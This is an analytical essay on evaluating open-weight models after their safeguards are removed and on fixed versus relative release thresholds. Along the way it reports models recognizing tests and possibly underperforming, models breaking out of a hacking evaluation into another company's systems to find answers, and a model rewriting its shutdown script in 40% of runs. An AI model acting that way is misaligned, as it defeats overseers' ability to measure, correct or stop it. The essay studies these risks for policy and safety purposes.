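OpenAI studied one model in depth. Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research organization FAR.AI, examined how the effect of removing safeguards changes as models get larger. They tested five models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and five from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They also published their software so that others could run the same tests.

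Their "safety gap" is the difference in dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model with its safeguards removed. They estimated dangerous capability as

E = A × R,

where A is the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks, and R is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. The multiple-choice questions are harmless in themselves, so refusals hardly affect A.

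Among the Llama models, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it greatly increased compliance. Most of the released models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the stripped ones answered up to 95%. If compliance were 5% before stripping and 95% after at every size, E would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest model and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. The increase would be about 0.5 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest, almost entirely because the largest model is more accurate on the biology questions.

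Except for the 70-billion-weight model, the released Llama models looked about equally safe at every size, because the larger ones refused reliably enough to hide their greater knowledge. A regulator who tested only released models would therefore have seen almost no increase in danger with size. The 70-billion-weight model answered many more dangerous requests than the others even before anyone modified it.

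E is only a rough measure. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so a model that knew nothing and refused nothing would score about 0.25 by guessing. The formula also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that E will be too high if it doesn't. But they only removed refusals and, unlike OpenAI, didn't train the models to be better at the harmful tasks, so E may not reflect skill that a determined attacker could add. They also studied only two model families, both with fairly simple safeguards, and the models are now old.

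### Errors that make a model look safer than it is

The method used to remove a model's refusals can distort the test result. Dombrowski and colleagues used two methods. One typically made the models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though it did less damage to larger models, while the other left quality about the same. The damage didn't show up in multiple-choice scores, so testers who used only the first method and checked only those scores could have published a model without realizing how useful it would be to a more careful attacker.

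OpenAI listed reasons why its attempt may have fallen short. Its training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. It gave the model only basic tools, and it didn't try restoring the biological material it had filtered out of the original training data. In cybersecurity, it may have been near the limit of the methods it did try, since none of the additional techniques raised scores by more than four percentage points. But Casper and colleagues point out that results are sensitive to small choices in how testers train a model, and that researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning and neglected other ways of modifying weights. Safeguards that withstand one kind of attack often fail against another. UK AISI likewise said its results probably underestimated the open models slightly.

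Tse and colleagues write that simulated attacks give a tighter upper bound on what people could extract from a model than ordinary tests do, but this is true only for attackers no better than the testers. A successful simulated attack proves that the model has the capability, while a failed one shows only that these testers did not extract it with the budget they had. A finding that a model has a dangerous skill is therefore usually stronger evidence than a finding that it doesn't.

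A test can also underestimate what a model can do if the model recognizes the test and performs worse than it could. Leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to Tse and colleagues. Training a model directly for high scores on dangerous tasks probably reduces this problem because it rewards success, but it can't guarantee that the model shows everything it can do.

Each of these errors lowers the measured C. If C is really 96 and the limit is 94, testers who measure 91 will let through a model that the rule should have stopped.

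### Errors that make a model look more dangerous than it is

A leading laboratory may also be much better than any real attacker at making a model dangerous. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it used its own most effective training methods, its own staff and several private datasets. It noted that assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. A criminal group with the same budget might get much less out of the model. If the rule stops a model that no real attacker could have made dangerous, the public loses a useful model without becoming any safer.

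Test tasks can also be easier than real attacks. UK AISI points out that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that gets through such a network may still fail against a well-defended company. In biology, answering written questions correctly is much easier than growing a pathogen, and most of OpenAI's biology questions tested harmless substitutes for the skills a weapon maker would need.

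A model may score well without using the skill the testers meant to measure. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that when OpenAI's models broke out of their test and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they were looking for the solutions to the hacking evaluation they were taking. Their score on that evaluation would have been worthless, although the break-in was itself alarming evidence of hacking skill. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions and saw no cheating with the browser.

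Benchmarks can also mislead in the opposite direction. OpenAI defines High in biology by how much a model helps novices, but compares the model's answers with those of experts with doctorates. A model that is worse than an expert at finding mistakes in procedures might still help a novice a great deal. Gpt-oss failed to match the experts on two troubleshooting tests, which is reassuring but doesn't settle whether it would help a novice. To measure that directly, testers would have to give novices the model and compare their work with that of novices without it.

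### The choice of attacker

Testers who made none of these errors could still reach opposite conclusions about the same model if they imitated different attackers. In an invented example, the limit on a dangerous-capability score is 94, and a new open model scores 82 when modified by an ordinary user, 88 by a skilled developer, 93 by a professional team and 97 by a well-resourced actor. The model's developer may publish it if the testers imitate any of the first three, but not if they imitate the fourth.

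One reason to imitate a strong attacker is that skilled teams can share the models they strip, as Tse and colleagues point out. In the example, an ordinary user who downloads the professional team's copy gets 93 from the model instead of 82. A team can cause this without bad intentions. METR gives the example of a biology startup that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. This case falls outside the threat OpenAI studied, so OpenAI's result gives little reassurance about it.

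Attack methods also get cheaper, and published weights stay available. An attack that needs a professional team today may need only a skilled developer in two years, so testers who imitate today's typical attacker will underestimate what a model makes possible over its lifetime. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile training, that much training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure how hard it would be for attackers to get the training data.

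But beyond some point, assuming a stronger attacker makes the test less useful. An actor that could build an equally good model gains little from downloading one, so OpenAI assumed an attacker who could not. The sensible choice is probably to imitate the strongest attacker that still needs the published weights, which might be a group with a few million dollars and some good engineers. It is hard to say how many such groups want to cause a catastrophe, and a regulator who thinks there are almost none could reasonably choose a weaker attacker for less severe harms.

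If a rule doesn't specify the attacker, a developer can make its model pass by simulating a weak attacker. The developer also has little reason to test thoroughly, because every improvement in its simulated attack raises C and makes release less likely. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests developers may game evaluations with superficial safeguards, and a release condition would make this more tempting.

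A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a smaller safety margin when more effort goes into the test. If the limit in the invented example is 100 before any margin, a developer that imitates a well-resourced actor might need a margin of only 2, so its score of 97 would pass. A developer that imitates a skilled developer might need a margin of 14, so its score of 88 would fail. Only the thorough tester could then publish, although both have the same model. To set those margins well, the regulator would need evidence of how much further a strong attacker usually gets than a weak one, and testers would have to run both kinds of attack on many models to provide it.

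## How many capable open models would have been stopped so far?

The ban argument depends on capable open models crossing the threshold. Developers have published enough strong open-weight models since mid-2025 to check whether they do. Checking a model requires a score from testers who removed its refusals and a stated limit to compare the score with, and both are rare. Tse and colleagues write that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, so an outsider mostly has to borrow the limits that companies wrote for their own closed models.

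Most of the public testing comes from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They have concentrated on hacking skill, and they test open models roughly as a downloader would receive them. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI switched off the service-level safeguards of the American closed models it used for comparison, but left every model's trained refusals in place. The two bodies worked together on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is broader and covers five kinds of risk.

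The table lists ten leading releases. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) named Qwen3.8, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 among the most capable open models last September, and linked to Meta's Muse Glimmer as one small enough for a personal device. The newest is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November 2026, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training data.

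| Model (developer) | Weights public | Did anyone test it with its refusals removed? | Result against a stated threshold | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Yes, OpenAI, with malicious fine-tuning | Below OpenAI's "High" level | Published |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | November 2025 | Unknown; CAISI measured its general and hacking skills | Unknown | Published |
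| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | No; UK AISI retried the few tasks it refused | None stated | Published |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | No; CAISI and UK AISI left its refusals in place | None stated | Published |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Due by 27 July 2026 | No; UK AISI and CAISI left its refusals in place, but they blocked no hacking tasks | None stated | Published |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 (DeepSeek) | 13 August 2026 | No; Concordia AI tested it without outside filters | Weaker than the best open and closed models; distance from any fixed limit unknown | Published |
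| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Planned for about 28 August 2026 | Unknown; Z.ai and partners ran a safety evaluation | Unknown | Delayed, then published |
| Qwen3.8 (Alibaba) | By September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Published |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | By September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Published |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 4 November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Published |

An "unknown" can't be counted as a pass or a fail, because the developer may have run a thorough test and kept the result private, or may not have tested at all.

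### What the government testers found

According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. When they gave it practical exploit-writing tasks with no stated criminal purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI didn't grade those answers for accuracy, so they show how readily the model responds but reveal little about whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

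The exploit-writing tasks came from ExploitBench, a benchmark that Carnegie Mellon University built around 41 recent flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web code. A model gets a vulnerable copy and tries to turn the flaw into the most powerful attack it can. Full marks require arbitrary code execution, the ability to make the target run any code the attacker wants.

Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on this test, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24.4% but far below the 76.2% average of the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the leading American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

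The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. They think a human expert would need about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the strongest American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten, which only four publicly released models, all closed, had done before. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody gives it a way in.

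For hacking, it hardly matters that the testers did not remove the models' trained refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards stopped none of the offensive tasks, and GLM-5.2's stopped none of the exploit-writing. However, the institutes did not train the models further for the harmful task, and GLM-5.3 later gave some idea of how much such training can add.

Kimi K3 is also a good example of a model that is very useful without being equally dangerous. It rivaled the best American models at front-end coding but was well behind them at exploits. The Decoder speculates that distillation may be the reason. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's models, as the White House alleged, it would have picked up general knowledge and programming but little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block those answers.

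The institutes also worked quickly, publishing their results on 23 July, a week after Kimi K3's launch and four days before its weights were due. By contrast, in early 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department then held the results for months, according to a former State Department official writing in Just Security. But no official was responsible for deciding whether Kimi K3 should be released, and Moonshot published the weights under a custom license, as TechInformed reported. Beijing could have intervened, but Tech Policy Press infers that Chinese officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

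### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners would get access, in controlled environments, while Z.ai tested the model and strengthened its controls. Concordia AI's Gabriel Wagner called it the first Chinese open release that a developer had publicly delayed on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

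This was partly Z.ai's own doing, because it had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in simulated environments. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up this training, with the largest gains in exploiting flaws rather than finding them. It says that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, some in the Linux kernel.

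GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. That makes the pair an accidental experiment in what further training can do to weights that anyone could download from June onward. On ExploitBench the score more than doubled:

| Model | Open weights? | ExploitBench score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 32.2% | UK AISI and CAISI |
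| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | No | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | No | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | No | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | No | 76.5% | Z.ai |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own run and 24.4% in the later figures, so a gap of two or three points isn't meaningful. Developers' own numbers are also somewhat suspect. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, the model did worse on several benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out of its report. Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match the institutes', which is mildly reassuring, though Z.ai may have reused them. Even if its score were a few points lower, GLM-5.3 would still be clearly ahead of every earlier open model in the table.

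OpenAI found that extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but GLM-5.3 is strong evidence that this doesn't hold for open models generally. A regulator who cleared GLM-5.2 on a score of about 24 would have cleared weights that could reach 54 with more training. Few attackers could have done this work, though. Z.ai is a leading laboratory with a large supply of practice environments, some of which it used AI agents to build. Whether 24 or 54 is the right score for GLM-5.2 therefore depends on which attacker the test assumes.

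Z.ai announced a waiting period for the weights, but no test score at which it would keep them private. It published hacking scores but has put no results from its safety evaluation in the model card. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the waiting period with OpenAI and Anthropic's open-ended requirement that organizations register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. During the delay, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT license.

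Partners can find and patch some flaws in two weeks, but Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modify or use the model afterward. The model's page on Hugging Face now shows about 410,000 downloads in a month.

Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skill near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* counters that the alarm may be overstated, because Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution in the institutes' tests. But Kimi K3, the older model, scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54%, so Kimi K3's failure is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 would fail too.

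### The DeepSeek assessment

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess V4-Pro-0813 and agreed on the fee in advance. Concordia AI says that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The testers compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and its own April predecessor. They ran the tests through an API, first with the provider's guardrails on and then with them off. Turning the guardrails off removed only the external filters, so the trained refusals stayed in place.

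The new model's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best closed model and the best open one in all five areas that Concordia AI examined: hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology it beat human baselines on some benchmarks, and Concordia AI thinks it may make some dual-use work easier, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed or interpreting DNA sequences.

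This release therefore probably added little risk. DeepSeek's own December policy would put such a model in its least restricted tier, although the policy is newer than the model.

Concordia AI found that the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk, when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to its responses. The provider's guardrails improved its resistance by between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the biggest gain in biology. A regulator that looked only at the hosted service would therefore greatly overestimate the safety of the downloadable version, which lacks those guardrails. Even the scores without guardrails cover only jailbreaks, not retraining.

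In Concordia AI's best-known result, the unguarded model rewrote a script meant to shut it down in 40% of runs. Concordia AI cautions that the model often recognized it was being tested on this kind of benchmark, so its behavior may not carry over to real use, where the rate could be higher or lower. A Chinese safety group had reached a similarly mixed verdict a month earlier, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). It found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring.

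Results from *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, are less reassuring about the V4-Pro family. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 79.3% of its questions on hazardous knowledge correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 78.6%. The large difference was in resistance to misuse over several turns, a safeguard that a downloader can remove. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 73.3 on resistance and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 99.6. When these two models did comply, their instructions were about equally complete.

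DeepSeek put the weights on Hugging Face on 13 August, according to NVIDIA (2026), and Concordia AI published its assessment 15 weeks later, on 26 November. The findings could inform the next model but came too late to stop this one.

### When open models reach the closed models' thresholds

Few open models have a result against a stated limit, so the best remaining approach is to estimate indirectly when they would reach one. This estimate takes the date when closed models reached the limit and adds an estimate of how far open models trail them.

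UK AISI made the most careful estimate of the lag between open and closed models, in July 2026. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could do to some that take a decade of experience. It then compared each open model with the closed models that did about as well and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched a model five months older. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which put it almost seven months behind. UK AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

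Other estimates are similar. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in June a senior official at the institute estimated the gap at five to seven months. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's hacking skill to Opus 4.6, but found its overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2. *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (Digital Watch) reports that CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier overall.

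The dates on the closed side are harder to interpret because companies rarely announce that a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. They say that they can't rule it out, and add safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because of the risk that it could help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI did it with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 because of biological risks, and with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 because of hacking risks. In April 2026, Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Its row in the table marks a level of ability at which a company restricted access, which is not quite the same as a formal threshold.

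| Closed model | Type of danger | Date | Lag added | Open models would get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Biological and chemical weapons | May 2025 | 6 to 10 months | November 2025 to March 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent | Biology | July 2025 | 6 to 10 months | January to May 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Hacking | February 2026 | 4 to 7 months | June to September 2026 |
| Mythos Preview | Hacking | April 2026 | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |

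The hacking rows agree fairly well with the direct evidence. GLM-5.2 came out in June and did about as well on UK AISI's short tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI had treated as "High" in hacking. So by OpenAI's precautionary standard, an open model had arguably reached "High" by June. GLM-5.3 came out in August with an ExploitBench score close to that of Mythos Preview. But one benchmark doesn't cover all of hacking, and UK AISI warned that its earlier results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

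The biology rows are little better than guesses. UK AISI measured the lag only in hacking and warns against drawing inferences about other abilities from it. An open model trained mostly for coding might be further behind in virology, and one whose developer filtered its training data might be further behind still. *FUSE* suggests a shorter lag, since it found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's hazardous knowledge was level with GPT-5.4's. OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below High in August 2025, which is consistent with the dates in the table but is weak evidence about 2026.

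Even for hacking, the table's dates could be too early or too late. If the company was too cautious and GPT-5.3-Codex was really below the line, open models reached the line later than the table shows, or haven't reached it yet. If attackers can add a lot of capability through further training, as GLM-5.3 suggests, open models reached it earlier. In August, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* announced that "multiple models cross key threshold" on Concordia's own monitoring platform, though the headline doesn't identify the models or indicate whether they are open.

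### The count

As far as outsiders can tell, no developer or government since mid-2025 has permanently withheld any of the ten models from the public because of a safeguards-removed assessment. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, and gpt-oss passed OpenAI's own test, judged by OpenAI's own threshold. Whether the other eight would have passed is unknown. The count of zero is a minimum, because it would miss any model that a company tested and quietly withheld because of the result.

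A rough count of the open models a binding rule would have stopped is possible only for hacking. A government could, for example, have banned open models that matched or exceeded the hacking ability of GPT-5.3-Codex, the level at which OpenAI first added precautions.

| Outcome | What happened | Estimate under that limit on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | None | 2: Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 |
| Delayed | 1: GLM-5.3 | None |
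| Borderline | None | 1: GLM-5.2 |
| Passed | 1: gpt-oss | 3: gpt-oss, Kimi K2 Thinking and the April version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Unknown | 8 | 4: DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, Qwen3.8, Muse Glimmer and Kimi K3.1 Pro |

GLM-5.2 is borderline because it matched GPT-5.3-Codex on short tasks but fell behind on long attacks. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were better than GLM-5.2, so they would probably have failed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched only an older model, and Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months before GPT-5.3-Codex and already trailed the American leaders at the time. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 is unclear because its scores conflict. In Z.ai's comparison it reached 83.3% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, but all eight models scored between 77% and 85%, so the test barely distinguishes them, and Concordia AI considers it weaker than the leaders.

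On these estimates, the critics' claim that nearly every capable open model would fail was false for 2025. It was roughly true for the strongest open models of summer 2026 when tested for hacking under this limit. A higher limit, set at the level of Mythos Preview, would have let Kimi K3 through with plenty of room. Only GLM-5.3 would have come close to that limit, and a few points of measurement error could put its score on either side.

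## Should the limit be fixed, or set by what is already available?

Under a fixed limit, testers ask whether a model with its safeguards removed could help someone cause a stated harm, such as a cyberattack that does half a billion dollars of damage. A limit set at the hacking skill of GPT-5.3-Codex or Mythos Preview would also be fixed, because it wouldn't change when somebody publishes a stronger open model. Under a relative limit, testers ask how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. The same model can fail under one kind of limit and pass under the other.

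The fixed rule is the release condition C < T − m. The relative rule is

C ≤ B + d,

where B is the score of the strongest comparable model already available and d is the increase that officials will tolerate. T stays put until somebody decides to change it. B goes up whenever a developer publishes something stronger.

### Where the idea of marginal risk comes from

The usual definition of marginal risk comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. It is the extra risk of misuse that open models bring beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. They criticized studies that showed language models giving out dangerous information but didn't check whether a search engine would have given it too.

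"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes six steps for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what already exists. An analyst names a threat, works out how serious it is without open models, and looks at how well existing defenses cope with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. The paper found existing research on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons too incomplete to show how large the marginal risk was, which does not mean that the risk was low.

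The paper sets out a way to analyze risk. A regulator who adopts the rule "publish if the added risk is small" goes further, and the worst problems with relative limits come from that step. Comparing one model with the tools available at the time is useful. But if a regulator repeats the comparison a hundred times, adding each approved model to the next baseline, the total risk can rise to a level nobody would have approved at the start.

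### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 is the fullest example of a developer turning the comparison with what is already available into a release procedure, but its standing is uncertain. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site 观察者网, reported that the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day. The article relied on copies that users had saved and gave no reason for the removal. The policy is therefore better evidence of how an open-weight developer would design such a rule than of what DeepSeek will do.

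According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek's evaluators assess the hosted service and the weights separately. For each, they ask in order what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Press reports differ on which open models need the test without service-level safeguards. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists it only among the conditions for the middle tier, which could mean that weaker models skip it. But 赵, 刘, 观察者网 and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) all describe it as a step for every model that DeepSeek plans to publish. The second reading is almost certainly right. It also fits 程's list, if DeepSeek made the test a general step and then repeated it in the conditions for the middle tier.

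DeepSeek labels its three tiers L1 (weaker than the strongest open model), L2 (as strong as that model or stronger) and L3 (as strong as the best closed models).

At L2, DeepSeek analyzes the model against red lines, levels of danger it treats as unacceptable. 程 reports that DeepSeek must also prioritize safety measures that keep working after release, and consider publishing in stages. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the ethics committee must approve the weights at both L2 and L3. It has at least seven members, from teams including management, security, legal and product, and can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that the teams running safety evaluations are organizationally independent of those managing releases. That is a sensible protection, but the people who decide still work mostly for the company that wants to publish.

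At L3 the analysis must also show the documented safety margin. If the company judges the residual risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

DeepSeek's policy uses a relative limit to decide which models must meet a fixed one. How much scrutiny a model gets depends mostly on the reference models. If the model is at L2 or L3, the red lines then determine whether its weights can be released.

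If ExploitBench alone had set the tiers for hacking, the mixture would have put the two strongest open releases of summer 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, in L2. Each beat every earlier open model on that test but fell well short of GPT-5.6 Sol. A fixed limit at the level of GPT-5.3-Codex would probably have stopped both, whereas DeepSeek's procedure could still have allowed their release after a red-line analysis and a committee vote.

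The weak point of the design is L1, where the relative limit is almost the only check on release. Suppose the strongest open model is already past a red line for hacking. A new model that is slightly worse at hacking is L1, so DeepSeek can publish it after an ordinary evaluation. The company's general promise not to release a model with unacceptable residual risk should prevent this, but L1 models don't need the red-line analysis that would reveal the problem.

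A smaller difficulty is that a company can normally test a rival's closed reference model only through the rival's service, where refusals and filters lower the score. That would set the L3 boundary too low and push more of DeepSeek's models into the strictest tier, which at least errs toward caution.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai, published in November 2026, starts from the same red lines, which cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. It takes them from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* 2.0, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and 观察者网 reports that DeepSeek drew on the same document. Concordia AI also assessed DeepSeek's August model for a fee, so it has a good deal of influence over where the limits for Chinese open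 models are set.

Under DeepSeek's policy, testers leave the model's trained refusals in place. The framework differs because Tse and colleagues want developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them, which they call the "upper envelope". The choice of what to test can matter more than where the limit is, as the jump in hacking skill from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 showed.

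The framework would also set lower thresholds for open weights, which would count the same danger twice if testers had already removed the model's safeguards and retrained it. A developer who adopts the framework therefore has to choose between lower thresholds and worst-case testing, or say how much of the reduction still applies after a worst-case test.

The green zone is the hardest of the framework's three to reach, because the risk must be broadly acceptable for both the base model and the modified versions that people are likely to make, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned ones. A model that crosses a red line enters the red zone, and the developer suspends its release.

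Tse and colleagues also use marginal risk, but mainly to decide how intensively to evaluate a model. They would give models that exceed the closed frontier the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, models level with it standard tests, and models well below it a simplified evaluation. This approach has a weakness if open models keep trailing closed ones by a steady few months. Each new open model might count as "below the frontier" and get the simplified evaluation, even as the skill in question kept growing. Their red lines are meant to catch this, but that depends on the simplified evaluation detecting when a model reaches one.

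DeepSeek's tiers reportedly allow the release of a model that is past a red line if it is slightly weaker than one already online. The framework's red zone makes no exception for such a model, even though both documents are Chinese, use the same red lines and appeared within weeks of each other.

### Ten small steps

The strongest argument for a relative limit is that it rarely blocks developers whose models are weaker than the best open ones. Usually only one or two open models lead in any risk area. A university or startup that publishes a weaker model would need little evidence to meet the limit, and stopping it would do little for safety because an attacker would pick the better model anyway. Most open developers would be left alone, which is what they want from any rule.

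If the limit depends on what is already available, each new leading model can raise it. Suppose a test measures the share of individual attack steps that a model gets right, and the best open model gets 68%. Officials allow a new model to beat the best existing one by up to 5 points. If developers then publish ten models, each 3 points above the last, all ten pass and the baseline rises to 98%.

The harm may grow much faster than the score. Suppose a serious attack takes 20 independent steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right with probability p finishes the attack with probability p^20.

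| Release | Steps the model gets right | Chance of finishing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 0.04% |
| 2nd | 74% | 0.2% |
| 4th | 80% | 1% |
| 6th | 86% | 5% |
| 8th | 92% | 19% |
| 10th | 98% | 67% |

Each release adds the same 3 percentage points to the model's per-step reliability and roughly doubles its chance of finishing the attack. The last three releases raise that chance from about 10% to 67%. Officials who compared each model only with the previous one would see nothing unusual about any of them. A fixed limit of 90% per-step reliability would have stopped the eighth. The exact figures are only illustrative, because real attackers can retry failed steps and real steps vary in difficulty, but a long task tends to go from nearly impossible to fairly easy over a narrow range of reliability.

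Both Chinese documents address the cumulative effect of successive releases. 程 reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates must record a harm's severity, its likelihood, the uncertainty about it, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to it. This is better than recording the marginal contribution alone. But 程 mentions no level of cumulative contribution at which DeepSeek has to stop, so an evaluator could find that the last ten releases had greatly increased the risk and DeepSeek could still release the eleventh. Tse and colleagues tell developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends have changed the right threshold for release, but they don't say who should do this when the ten releases came from six companies.

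A regulator could deal with accumulation by freezing the baseline. Instead of comparing each model with the strongest one available that week, testers would compare it with the strongest one available on a set date, and allow a total increase D above that score. If the score on that date is B₀, the rule becomes

C ≤ B₀ + D.

In the example, B₀ is 68. With D at 15, the fifth release, at 83%, would pass and the sixth, at 86%, would not. Because B₀ + D never changes, this is a fixed limit. I think this is also the best use of marginal risk. Officials have some idea of what happened when models of that strength were available, so the comparison helps them choose a sensible number, which they then keep.

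### Who gains when the baseline moves

A moving baseline also gives developers bad incentives. Suppose the best open model scores 74 and two laboratories each have a new one that scores 83. With an allowance of 5, neither may publish, because the highest permitted score is 79. If the less careful laboratory publishes anyway, or the rule doesn't apply to it, the baseline rises to 83 and the careful laboratory can publish the next day. By then the less careful laboratory has had the attention and the first users, and the careful one has learned that waiting costs money and that another laboratory's release will make its own model acceptable.

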